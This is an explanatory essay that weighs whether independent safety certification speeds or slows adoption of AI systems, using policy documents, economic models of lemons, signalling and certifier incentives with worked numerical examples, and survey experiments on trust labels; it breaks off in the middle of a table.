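# Does third-party safety certification speed or slow the adoption of AI systems?

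## The claim, and what certification and adoption mean

In third-party certification, a body independent of both seller and buyer states in writing that a product, system or organisation meets a specified standard. The practice is common where buyers cannot easily check quality for themselves, as with electrical appliances, radio transmitters and energy-efficient buildings. Many AI systems are even harder for buyers to check. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort scans sees the output every day but may never learn how many tumours the system missed. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot fully judge its quality even after using it.

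Growing numbers of policymakers, industry leaders and campaigners have called for independent assessment of AI, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). One commercial argument for it is that buyers will use AI sooner and more widely if they can trust certified systems. Opponents expect it to add cost and delay. The two sides often mean different things by "certification", and "adoption" is an even less precise term.

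### The claim and its opposite

The most official statement of the claim is in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which says that "assurance can increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth". Assurance here means any activity that gives others grounds to trust a system, including testing, audit and certification. The reasoning goes back at least to *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government advisory body. It argues that organisations hold back from AI because they doubt that it will work for them or fear a public backlash.

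The 2025 roadmap supports certification less than it first appears to, for two reasons. Its scope excludes the certification of AI products, and its first step is to build a profession of AI assurers, with a code of ethics and perhaps, later, certificates for individual assessors. Its growth forecast also has wider use of AI creating demand for assurance, while the claim depends on assurance creating demand for AI. The UK government valued the British AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall.

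American sources make stronger claims about certification. In *Market Development* (2024), a chapter of a longer report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, says that certification programmes could enlarge the market for trustworthy AI by giving buyers information they lack. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that credible third-party auditing "unlocks broader AI adoption". They argue that a shared assessment saves effort because many buyers can rely on it, which lets firms without their own AI safety experts decide to deploy. This is plausible, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

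*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for certification itself. It argues that buyers cannot tell a firm that spends heavily on safety teams, compliance and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) from a rival with the same marketing language. They therefore discount both, as in the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", and the careful firm cannot charge more for its care. Investors have a similar problem. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem, because a firm that publishes its system's weaknesses reveals them to plaintiffs and competitors, while a silent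 rival avoids that exposure.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, from the EU AI Act to a Swiss consumer label, and asked, among other things, whether each provides a usable market signal. They scored six at "none", three at "partial" and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label at "strong". They picked the ten for variety and did the scoring themselves, so the tally is their considered opinion. They propose an independent, tiered certificate based on how deployed systems perform in the world, whereas most current schemes look at a firm's internal process. The upper tiers would require evidence that the system benefits people. The aim is to make trustworthiness "measurable, comparable, and commercially rewarded".

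The authors concede that buyers may not care enough about certification, because price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions. They answer that procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks should take the certificate into account. This is sensible, but the claim then no longer rests only on trust. If a public agency may buy only certified systems, certified sellers gain even if nobody trusts them more. The promised reward also goes to the trustworthy firm, so total use of AI could stay the same. The same is true of *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for private verification bodies under government oversight. In that proposal, companies that follow best practice gain an advantage in the market.

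NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) takes the other side. NetChoice is a trade association for internet companies. The bill required large developers of the most capable models to commission yearly independent audits from January 2028, with penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice objected that no recognised audit standards or certified auditors existed, that compliance would take money away from research, and that the burden would be heavier for startups than for large incumbents. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* reports that Illinois has since enacted a yearly audit requirement. Because NetChoice was opposing compulsory audits, its testimony is no direct evidence about voluntary certificates. It is also more concerned with where firms will develop AI than with whether customers will use it.

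Supporters also admit that certification has drawbacks. The UK government cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the expense. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit costs to remain however efficient the process becomes, and they warn that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones will be at a disadvantage.

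### What a certificate is

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The supplier is the first party, the buyer or user is the second, and a third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. A consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control still counts as first party.

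In an audit, an auditor gathers information about something and judges how far it meets requirements set in advance. A certificate is a statement that the requirements are met. An audit does not always lead to a certificate, and can end instead in a critical report or a confidential letter to the board. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that the certifier itself is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain that body is UKAS, which in September 2025 was piloting accreditation for organisations that certify firms' AI management systems.

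Government approval differs from all of these because a public authority makes a legally binding decision about whether a firm may sell or use a product. Government approval and private certification can be combined. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, explains that the US communications regulator requires makers of radio transmitters to obtain certification from private bodies it has approved. Some recent US state laws and bills on AI use a similar arrangement, in which a government approves a private body, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), to assess AI systems.

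A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, and so cannot support confidence that the pot is safe. An AI standard might similarly cover only a firm's paperwork, or only the model's behaviour in a laboratory test.

Certification schemes differ in three ways that matter for adoption. The first is whether they are voluntary, like ENERGY STAR, the US label for energy-efficient products, or compulsory, like the certification of radio transmitters. A voluntary certificate can set its holder apart from rivals. Compulsory certification doesn't do this, because every lawful seller has it, but it may raise buyers' confidence in the whole market by keeping the worst products out. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies handle customer data, is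 voluntary in law, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how it became almost obligatory in practice as large corporate buyers began to demand it of their suppliers.

A certificate may also cover either a product or the way an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers the organisation. A certifier checks that the firm has policies, controls and responsible people in place, so a firm could pass while selling a system that doesn't benefit its users. Product certificates can miss risks from how the company operates. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing one model in isolation misses risks from a company's security, governance and internal use of unreleased systems.

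Marks can be pass/fail, like ENERGY STAR, or graded, like LEED, the green-building scheme whose certificates run from "certified" through silver and gold to platinum. Grades let a seller show that its product exceeds the minimum. A LEED grade describes the building, whereas the four "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how thoroughly the auditor looked and how little the auditor took on trust. A high assurance level therefore means the findings are well founded, though they could be unfavourable. A hurried buyer might easily mistake it for a high grade for the AI system itself.

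### What counts as adoption

Adoption means actual use of AI systems. Stated intentions, purchases and short trials are easier to measure and are often used as substitutes. But a person may tell a researcher that she would use a certified chatbot and never open one, and a company may buy licences that its staff ignore or drop a system after a month. Continued use also varies in degree. NC State University's *Technology Adoption* (2017), a set of teaching slides on farm technology, distinguishes whether farmers adopt at all from whether they adopt fully or partially.

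A certified seller's own sales are probably the most misleading substitute for a measure of adoption. Suppose that 40 of 100 hospitals use an AI system for reading scans, 20 from each of two suppliers. One supplier obtains a certificate, and ten of its rival's customers switch to it. Its sales rise by half, which would look impressive in a case study, but the number of hospitals using AI is still 40. The switch may well be good for patients if the certified system is safer, but it is not evidence that certification speeds adoption.

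"Adoption" can also refer to the label rather than the product, as when the NTIA reports that ENERGY STAR "has achieved widespread adoption". Many manufacturers can adopt a label without selling any more refrigerators.

Speed and final level also need separating. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers took up a new kind of seed and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each area:

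P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the share of use at time t, K is the ceiling that use approaches, b sets how steeply use climbs, and a sets the curve's position in time, which determines when uptake begins. Griliches (1960) noted similar curves in doctors' use of new drugs. Certification could affect each parameter separately, and in opposite directions. Griliches attributed late starts in some areas to delays in developing suitable hybrids and to the late arrival of seed producers. According to NC State University, seed supply also depended on the profit seed companies expected. If getting a certificate takes suppliers money or time, it could likewise delay the start of uptake, even if the certificate later persuades more buyers.

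A hypothetical example shows why the date of measurement matters. Without certification, use of an AI tool rises toward a ceiling of 60% of firms, with a steepness of b = 0.5 per year and the halfway point in year six. With certification, the steepness is the same, but the halfway point comes a year later and the ceiling is 80%. In year three, about 11% of firms use the tool without certification and 10% with it. The curves cross around year six, and by year ten the figures are 53% and 65%. A researcher who stopped at year three would correctly report that certification slowed adoption, but would miss that it raised the level adoption eventually reached.

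### From certificate to use

Certification raises adoption through trust only if five conditions hold. The certificate must be informative, meaning that good systems obtain it more often than bad ones. Buyers must notice it. It must change their beliefs about the system, and then their behaviour. The extra use must also exceed the use lost to the certificate's cost and delay.

Suppose half the systems on offer meet the standard, and a certifier passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. A certified system then has a 75% chance of meeting the standard (0.45 out of 0.60), compared with 50% for a system picked at random. If the certifier instead passes 80% of the failing systems, the chance drops to 53%, and the certificate provides almost no information. A false pass is a certificate for a system that fails the standard or is unsafe despite meeting it.

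Some firms drop out at each of the later links. Of 100 hesitant firms, perhaps 60 notice a certificate, 30 think better of the system because of it, and 10 go on to use the system. If the price rises to pay for the certificate and that puts off 12 other firms, total use falls even though the certificate persuaded 10.

The first link can also fail while the rest hold. The CDEI distinguishes people's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness, and calls trust in an untrustworthy system misplaced. A worthless certificate would still speed adoption if buyers believed it. Some of the resulting harm might be external, meaning that it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller and whom no purchase decision protects.

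The five links describe certification as a signal, an observable mark that good sellers can obtain more easily than bad ones, so that buyers can tell them apart. Certification can also act as a barrier to entry if its cost or delay burdens new or small suppliers more than established ones. This can reduce adoption by leaving buyers with fewer products and higher prices, even when every certificate is accurate.

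The remaining route is legal. A certificate gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, as ISO/IEC note in their definitions, but a legislature can make it a liability shield, a rule that reduces a firm's exposure to lawsuits if it holds a certificate or has complied with a standard. The NTIA suggests such "safe harbors" as a way to encourage firms to seek certification. Brundage and colleagues argue more modestly that an audit helps a firm deploying AI show in court that it took reasonable care. Either could encourage use by reducing the deployer's legal risk, even if buyers think no better of the system. The danger is that unsafe systems will be used more widely while the people they harm have less recourse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed regime could do more to protect AI companies than people.

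Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question. Economic models can show the conditions under which each route works, but not whether those conditions hold. Experiments that show a certificate to only some participants can isolate its effect on belief, though many measure only what people say they intend to do. Sales records from other markets capture real purchases, but they often can't separate new buyers from those who switched products, and findings about restaurants or refrigerators may not apply to AI models. Fees and waiting times are easy to document, while firms that never entered the market because of them leave no records. Figures from AI markets are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret, because firms choose whether to seek a certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues mention surveys in which firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster,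 but this may be because well-run firms do both.

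## Economic models of certification and adoption

Whether a certificate brings more buyers into a market depends on why they were staying out. Most economic models of certification assume that buyers stay out because they know less about quality than sellers do. These models can show what must be true for a certificate to raise adoption, but not how large the effect is in AI markets.

### The market for lemons

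Akerlof (1970) used the example of second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon". A buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

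In Akerlof's numerical version, car quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p, owners offer only cars with quality below p, so the average car for sale has quality p/2 and is worth 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers won't pay p for it, so no cars are sold at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that a good AI system is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 50 to supply. A bad one is worth minus 50, because its errors cost the buyer more than it saves, and costs 20 to supply. Sellers know which kind they have. Buyers know only the share q of systems on offer that are good, and sellers charge the most that buyers will pay. An uncertified system is then worth, on average,

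100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50.

Sellers of good systems need at least 50 to cover their costs, so uncertified trade survives only if q is at least 2/3.

At q = 0.6, the average system is worth 40, and sellers of good systems leave the market rather than accept that price. Sellers of bad systems would accept it, but buyers can infer that only bad systems remain, so they buy nothing. No systems are used, even though 60 of every 100 would benefit their buyers. With accurate certification, the 60 good systems sell at 100 each. Each sale creates a gain of 50, for a total of 3,000 before the cost of certification.

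At q = 0.9 the average system is worth 85, and all 100 sell without a certificate. The 90 good systems create 4,500 in net value. Each of the ten bad ones destroys 70 (the buyer's loss of 50 plus the supply cost of 20), which leaves 3,800. An accurate certificate raises the total to 4,500 by removing the bad systems, but the number in use falls from 100 to 90. The gain of 700 is about 7.80 per certified system, so if certification costs more than that per system, it leaves buyers and sellers as a group poorer and also reduces the use of AI.

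So Akerlof's argument supports the claim that certification speeds adoption only where distrust has stopped or nearly stopped trade. A market that grows quickly without certificates is probably closer to q = 0.9, though its buyers may instead be overestimating q.

Akerlof named other remedies for uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A brand protects buyers because disappointed customers can stop buying it, but this does little for customers who never find out that the product failed. Guarantees have a similar weakness. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that they are uncommon for professional services, whose quality customers struggle to judge even afterwards. The case for outside assessment is therefore stronger for credence goods like these than for used cars.

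### False passes and harm to outsiders

No certifier is perfectly accurate. Suppose that every good system passes but so does a share f of the bad ones. At q = 0.6, with 100 systems on offer, 60 good systems and 40f bad ones then carry certificates. Good sellers stay in the market if the average certified system is worth at least 50:

(60 × 100 − 40f × 50) / (60 + 40f) ≥ 50.

This holds for any f up to 0.75. At that limit, the certifier passes three-quarters of the bad systems, and a third of the systems in use are bad. The market still works, in the sense that buyers break even on average and know it. Sellers of good systems also break even. Only the sellers of the 30 bad systems profit. Each system costs them 20 and sells for 50, so they earn 900 in total.

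Suppose each bad system in use also does 100 of external harm, meaning damage to people who neither bought nor sold it, such as job applicants whom an employer's system wrongly rejects. The 30 bad systems then do 3,000 of harm, while buyers and sellers gain 900. The net loss is 2,100 before certification costs, even though every trade is voluntary.

| Per 100 systems offered | In use | Of which bad | Gain to buyers and sellers | External harm | Total |
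|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.6, no certificate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q = 0.6, no false passes | 60 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| q = 0.6, f = 0.3 | 72 | 12 | 2,160 | 1,200 | 960 |
| q = 0.6, f = 0.75 | 90 | 30 | 900 | 3,000 | −2,100 |
| q = 0.9, no certificate | 100 | 10 | 3,800 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| q = 0.9, no false passes | 90 | 0 | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |

At q = 0.6, use rises from 60 to 72 to 90 as the certifier becomes more careless, then drops to zero once f passes 0.75. Ranking these certifiers by uptake would therefore put the worst one first. The total already turns negative at an f of about 0.44. Between 0.44 and 0.75, buyers have good reason to rely on the certificate, but society would be better off if the market had stayed closed. Buyers' trust limits how careless a certifier can be, but only to the extent that the carelessness harms buyers themselves.

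The figure of 100 for external harm is arbitrary, but at f = 0.75 any external harm above 30 per bad system makes the total negative.

### When a certificate separates good sellers from bad

Sellers of bad products also want certificates, so a certificate's accuracy depends partly on who applies. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a costly signal can distinguish two groups, using education as his example. An employer can't observe whether an applicant's output will be worth 1 or 2. Education doesn't raise productivity in the example, but y units of it cost a less productive person y and a more productive person y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive people get no education if 2 − y* is below 1, and more productive people get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold for any y*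 between 1 and 2, and the employer's belief that educated people produce more then proves correct. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer couldn't use education to distinguish them.

With an AI certificate, the difference in cost has to come from the assessment itself. Let each applicant pay a fee of c per system sold, whether it passes or fails. If buyers expect certified systems to be good, they pay 100. A good seller gains 50 − c. A bad seller gains 80 by passing, but passes only with probability f, and so expects 80f − c. Only good sellers apply if

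80f < c < 50.

Even if the test would pass 30% of bad systems (f = 0.3), any fee between 24 and 50 makes every certificate accurate, because it deters bad sellers but not good ones. If f is above 0.625, any fee high enough to deter bad sellers also deters good ones.

Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, raising y* above 1 uses up resources without improving the sorting. If half the applicants are productive, everyone would earn 1.5 with no education. With education, even the productive applicants end up with less than 1.5 after paying for it.

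Something similar can happen to AI sellers at q = 0.9. Suppose a certificate costs 30 per system. If nobody certifies, a good seller earns 35, and a certificate would cut that to 20, so nobody has a reason to start. But if buyers expect good sellers to certify, they assume an uncertified system is bad and won't buy it at any price, so good sellers pay the 30 and earn 20. Either situation can persist. Under universal certification, use is lower, and the total gain to buyers and sellers falls from 3,800 to 1,800 if the fee pays for real work. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim also find that certification can make the uncertified market collapse, and in their model most of the damage comes from effects like this rather than from the direct cost.

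Spence also found that a certificate can be in demand even when it conveys no information. If employers assume that everyone without a diploma is unproductive, productive and unproductive workers alike will get one, provided it costs less than the pay they would otherwise lose. The diploma then doesn't distinguish the two groups, but anyone who skipped it would be paid less. SOC 2, the data-handling standard, could in principle work like this. Neither Spence's model nor corporate buyers' insistence on SOC 2 shows whether it does.

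### Why good sellers may stay silent

A seller of a good AI system might not need a certifier if it could publish test results that buyers can check. Dranove and Jin trace the classic argument for this to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published it in 1981. Suppose AI systems come in four equally common grades, worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to buyers. If no seller publishes results, buyers pay the average, 70. The best seller can gain 30 by publishing. Once it does, the remaining systems are worth 60 on average, so the seller of the 80-grade system gains 20 by publishing. The average then falls to 50, so the 60-grade seller publishes too. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer its grade from that. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, buyers would learn every system's grade through voluntary disclosure, and compulsory disclosure would waste money.

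If disclosure costs 15, the best two sellers still publish their grades, because doing so gains them 30 and 20 before that cost. The 60-grade seller would gain only 10, so it stays silent, and buyers pay 50 for a system without a published grade, which might be worth 60 or 40. Dranove and Jin credit Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982) with showing that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some quality threshold disclose. Jovanovic also showed that if cost is the only obstacle, mandatory disclosure costs more than the information is worth. For AI firms, the cost includes legal and competitive exposure as well as testing.

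Unravelling needs several other conditions, and AI markets probably violate most of them. Quality has to be measurable on a single scale, sellers have to know where they stand on it, and buyers have to notice when a seller withholds information and assume the worst. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. A seller that publishes six good results and omits a bad one doesn't appear to be withholding anything.

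Competition can also discourage firms from disclosing their quality. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when buyers have different tastes, even a high-quality firm may not disclose its quality when doing so is free. Dranove and Jin explain that better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, so disclosure starts a price war. Sometimes every firm in an industry may prefer not to disclose. In Dranove and Jin's example, a cigarette manufacturer with a less harmful brand had little interest in advertising the fact, because it would have reminded customers that all cigarettes are harmful. A certificate for "safe" AI could conceivably deter some users in the same way, by alerting them to a danger they hadn't considered.

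Dranove and Jin describe models in which compulsory disclosure leads firms that don't yet know their own quality to investigate it less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. An AI developer required to publish every dangerous behaviour it finds would have a similar reason to test less thoroughly.

Certification fees are often fixed, which can make them a barrier to entry for small sellers. Suppose a certificate costs 50,000 however many systems the firm sells. A good seller with a margin of 50 per unit needs 1,000 sales to recover the fee. The fee works out to 5 per unit for an established firm with 10,000 sales, but 100 per unit, twice the margin, for a newcomer with 500. The newcomer therefore stays uncertified, and buyers treat it as a bad seller.

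A fixed fee also interferes with Spence's condition, because it sorts sellers by size. A large seller of bad systems, with 10,000 sales and a 30% chance of passing, applies because it can expect to gain 24 per unit for a fee of 5 per unit. If all bad sellers are large and apply, certified systems at q = 0.6 are worth only 75 on average. A good seller's margin then falls to 25, so it needs 2,000 sales to recover the fee. False passes therefore make it harder for honest small firms to afford certification. Whether actual fees are high enough to keep such firms out is an empirical question.

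### Minimum standards

A government can also ban systems below a certain quality. In the example with q = 0.6, a ban on bad systems restores trade, just as an accurate certificate does, because buyers know that every remaining system is good. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, analysed such standards as a response to Akerlof's problem. He found that they raise welfare in some cases but are not generally the ideal solution, and that an industry allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high. A strict standard benefits existing suppliers by keeping out competitors, even when it doesn't help buyers.

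According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would often be better than licensing. Its advantage is that buyers may still choose the uncertified product. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but argued that a lemons problem alone doesn't justify regulation. In his model, a minimum standard may or may not be desirable.

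In Shapiro's 1983 model of reputation, a minimum quality standard helps some buyers and hurts others. Sellers can profit by cutting quality until buyers notice, so high-quality goods have to sell for more than they cost to make honesty worthwhile. Shapiro treats this premium as the return on a firm's investment in its reputation. A minimum standard limits how much a seller can save by cheating, so the premium can shrink and buyers of high-quality goods pay less. But even the best possible standard will generally exclude some items that some consumers would like to buy. Suppose a basic AI system costs 20 to supply and is worth 30 to a small firm that uses it for routine letters. A standard written for hospitals would remove the system from the market, preventing some harmless adoption and losing a gain of 10 on every sale. Shapiro's model also assumes that buyers eventually discover a drop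 in quality, which users of an AI system may never do.

Better information doesn't always help buyers. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) summarised a model by the finance professor Jonathan Berk and a co-author in which licensing leaves consumers as a whole worse off, and so does simply telling them how good each practitioner is. One likely reason is that good practitioners raise their prices once customers can identify them. The model is about professions, but AI sellers with a trusted certificate could also raise their prices, which would offset some of the increase in use that comes from greater trust.

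### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A commercial certifier decides what to reveal with its own revenue in mind. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models the extreme case, a certificate with no content. In that case applied to the AI example at q = 0.9, the certifier tests nothing and issues a certificate to anyone who pays 35 per system. Buyers believe that a seller without one must be bad. Certified systems are worth 85 on average, as before, so a good seller makes 35 and hands all of it to the certifier, because it could sell nothing without the certificate. The certifier collects 3,500 of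 the 3,800 available, while buyers learn nothing and use doesn't change.

In this example the certifier can earn more by testing, because bad systems destroy value. It could certify only the 90 good systems, charge 50 for each and collect 4,500. But it has no reason to grade the good systems as well, because it would earn less. Suppose half of them are worth 120 and half are worth 80. Under a plain pass mark they all sell at 100, and their sellers will all pay 50 for certification. If the certificate showed the grade, sellers of the weaker half would pay no more than 30. With a single fee, the certifier could then collect 30 from all 90 sellers (2,700) or 70 from the 45 with better systems (3,150).

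*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) proves a general version of this. A certifier that has to charge a flat fee maximises its profit by giving different qualities the same grade. If its fee can vary with the grade, it can reveal quality fully and earn just as much (in the example, 70 from each of the better 45 sellers and 30 from each of the others is again 4,500). Flat fees were a popular reform proposal after the 2007–09 financial crisis, when regulators suspected rating agencies of inflating grades that paid better. Pollrich and Strausz find that the reform makes markets less transparent but leaves trade just as efficient. But their model has a single buyer, so a product can never go to the wrong customer. Where buyers differ, a coarser certificate could do harm, for example if a hospital needed the 120-grade system and got one that would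 have suited a marketing agency.

Coarse marks are common. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) note in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, typically keep exact test results confidential. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. They also find that a social planner would set a higher standard than the market does. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard than the market but, to maximise its revenue, tests fewer products.

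Celik and Strausz's main result concerns sellers who are unsure of their own product's quality, which fits AI developers rather well. A certifier can reveal what the seller already knows, or it can run tests to learn something new. They prove that a profit-maximising monopolist reveals everything the seller knows but limits testing. It offers contracts at different prices, so that each seller's choice shows how confident it is. If the cheap contract included an informative test, confident sellers would choose it because they expect to pass, and the certifier would have to cut its other prices to stop them. In their running example, the gain from trade is 0.25 without certification and would be 0.50 if buyers knew the true quality. The certifier's preferred menu includes no informative tests and achieves 0.33. For advanced AI, testing matters more than revealing what the developer already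 knows, because the worst surprises are likely to be failures the developer doesn't know about.

Competition between certifiers may help, since Lizzeri found that it can lead to full revelation. Dranove and Jin are less optimistic in their survey, partly because sellers can apply to several certifiers and show only the best result. Suppose each certifier passes 30% of bad systems and their errors are independent. A bad seller who tries two certifiers gets at least one certificate 51% of the time, and one who tries four does so 76% of the time. At q = 0.6, 76% is just over the 75% limit, so the market closes again, even though each certifier is as accurate as before.

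The example has so far held q fixed, but sellers also choose what to build. Without a certificate, a seller saves 30 by building a bad system and gets the same price for it, so good systems should gradually disappear whatever q was at the start. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier strengthens the incentive to build well, though quality stays below the level that fully informed buyers would get. This may be a more important benefit than reassuring hesitant buyers, but it requires a more accurate certifier. At a price of 100, a good system earns 50 and a bad one earns 80f on average, so building well pays only if f is below 0.625. A certifier with an f of 0.7 would revive the market at q = 0.6 but give every seller a reason to build bad systems.

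### Two AI providers and users who cannot judge them

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, two firms compete for users, who each lean towards one firm for reasons other than quality, such as how well its system fits their existing software. Each firm first decides whether to build a basic or a more reliable system. The reliable system makes fewer errors, which is worth v to a user, but it is slower, costs more per user and needs an upfront investment. A firm that builds it can then buy certification, which is always truthful. Only a share λ of users can understand the certificate, though more spending on certification raises that share. Finally, the firms set prices.

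Every user notices the delay, which costs them ℓ, but only the share λ takes the better reliability into account when choosing. The average advantage that users see in the reliable system is therefore

Δ = λv − ℓ.

In an illustrative case, reliability is worth 20, the delay costs 2 and the extra supply cost is 3, so the reliable system is better by 15 per user. If 20% of users understand the certificate, users see an average advantage of 2, which doesn't cover the extra supply cost. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' formulas to these numbers, with 10 for the strength of users' attachment to one firm. Amounts are per user in the whole market and ignore the cost of certification.

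| Users who understand the certificate | Most a firm would invest in reliability | Most that would be worth investing overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 6.3 | 10.6 |

If the investment needed is 5 and half the users understand the certificate, both firms build the basic system, although everyone together would be better off if one built the reliable system. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap, and it can occur even when the certificate is honest and the better technology exists.

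They attribute the trap to limited understanding, and the table partly supports this. But a gap remains in the bottom row, where every user understands. A firm that improves its product has to pass part of the benefit to its customers through lower prices, so it invests too little even when they are fully informed. Clearer certificates would therefore reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

The same formulas imply that making certification cheaper and easier to understand raises the return on reliability. A minimum standard that forces both firms to be reliable is worthwhile if the gain per user exceeds twice the investment, since both firms have to make it. Zhang and colleagues consider such a standard too blunt where many uses are low-stakes. Liability works even if users understand nothing, because it makes the unreliable system more expensive to supply.

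The model leaves out much of what can go wrong with a certificate. It has no false passes and doesn't explicitly include harm to outsiders. Its users ignore a certificate they can't read, whereas real users might trust one they don't understand. The number of firms is fixed at two, so a fee can't keep any firm out. Everything happens once, so reputations can't form and certificates can't go out of date.

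Zhang and colleagues assume that AI is valuable enough for every user to buy from one of the two firms. This technical assumption is the most important one for the question of adoption because it keeps total use constant, so certification can only move users from one firm to the other. Their model may explain why reliable AI is undersupplied, but it can't show whether certificates would lead people who don't use AI now to adopt it. The model would need to let users refuse both systems, as Akerlof's buyers can refuse to buy a car.

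## Experiments with users, buyers and managers

Economic models assume that buyers react sensibly to a certificate. Experiments can test this assumption, usually by randomly assigning people to see the same AI system with or without a certification label.

Most of these experiments measure only what people say they would do. One experiment paid people for decisions that they could hand over to an AI system, but it tested the disclosure of quality information, not certification.

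### How much a label raises stated intentions

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with fictional AI systems. For the first, the researchers recruited 128 people through social media and direct messages. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI system, MyJob, decides whom to invite for an interview. Half also saw a "trustworthy AI" label and a short explanation of it. Everyone rated statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The label raised the average rating by 1.10 points.

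The second study used the same scenario with 232 people recruited the same way. The simple label raised stated intention by 2.21 points, and a more detailed version that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.46.

The third study was much larger, with 846 people recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Some rated systems that decide on job or university applications, and others rated systems that recommend music or television series. Average intention to use was 3.40 for an unlabelled system and 4.04 for one with the detailed label. This gain of 0.64 points is about a quarter of the gain from the same label in the second study.

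The UK result is the best guide to how the public would answer. Participants in the first two studies were about 28 on average and lived mostly in Germany, and people who respond to a researcher's direct message may guess what the researcher hopes to find. The simple label also had twice as large an effect in the second study than in the first, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.61 to 1.59 and 1.93 to 2.48) don't overlap. De Almeida and colleagues treat the three studies as replications, which is fair for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

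On this scale, 4 is the neutral midpoint, so the label moved the average UK participant from mild reluctance to indifference. Adoption depends on how many people move from refusing to agreeing, which an average doesn't measure. A rise of 0.64 could come from 64% of people each moving up one point, which might produce hardly any new users, or from about 11% moving from firm refusal to firm agreement.

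An earlier study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), found smaller gains. It surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender, and tested a real mark, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues later rated as a strong market signal. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their willingness to use each system from 0 to 100. Participants then read about the label and rated the same systems again as certified. Average willingness rose from 52.9 to 61.3 in the high-stakes cases and from 71.5 to 76.2 in the low-stakes ones.

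This design has no control group. People who answer the same question again after reading about a label can easily see what the researchers are interested in, and some may have raised their ratings for that reason. The table converts both papers' results to a share of the rating scale's full range.

| Participants | Comparison | Label | Rise in stated willingness to use |
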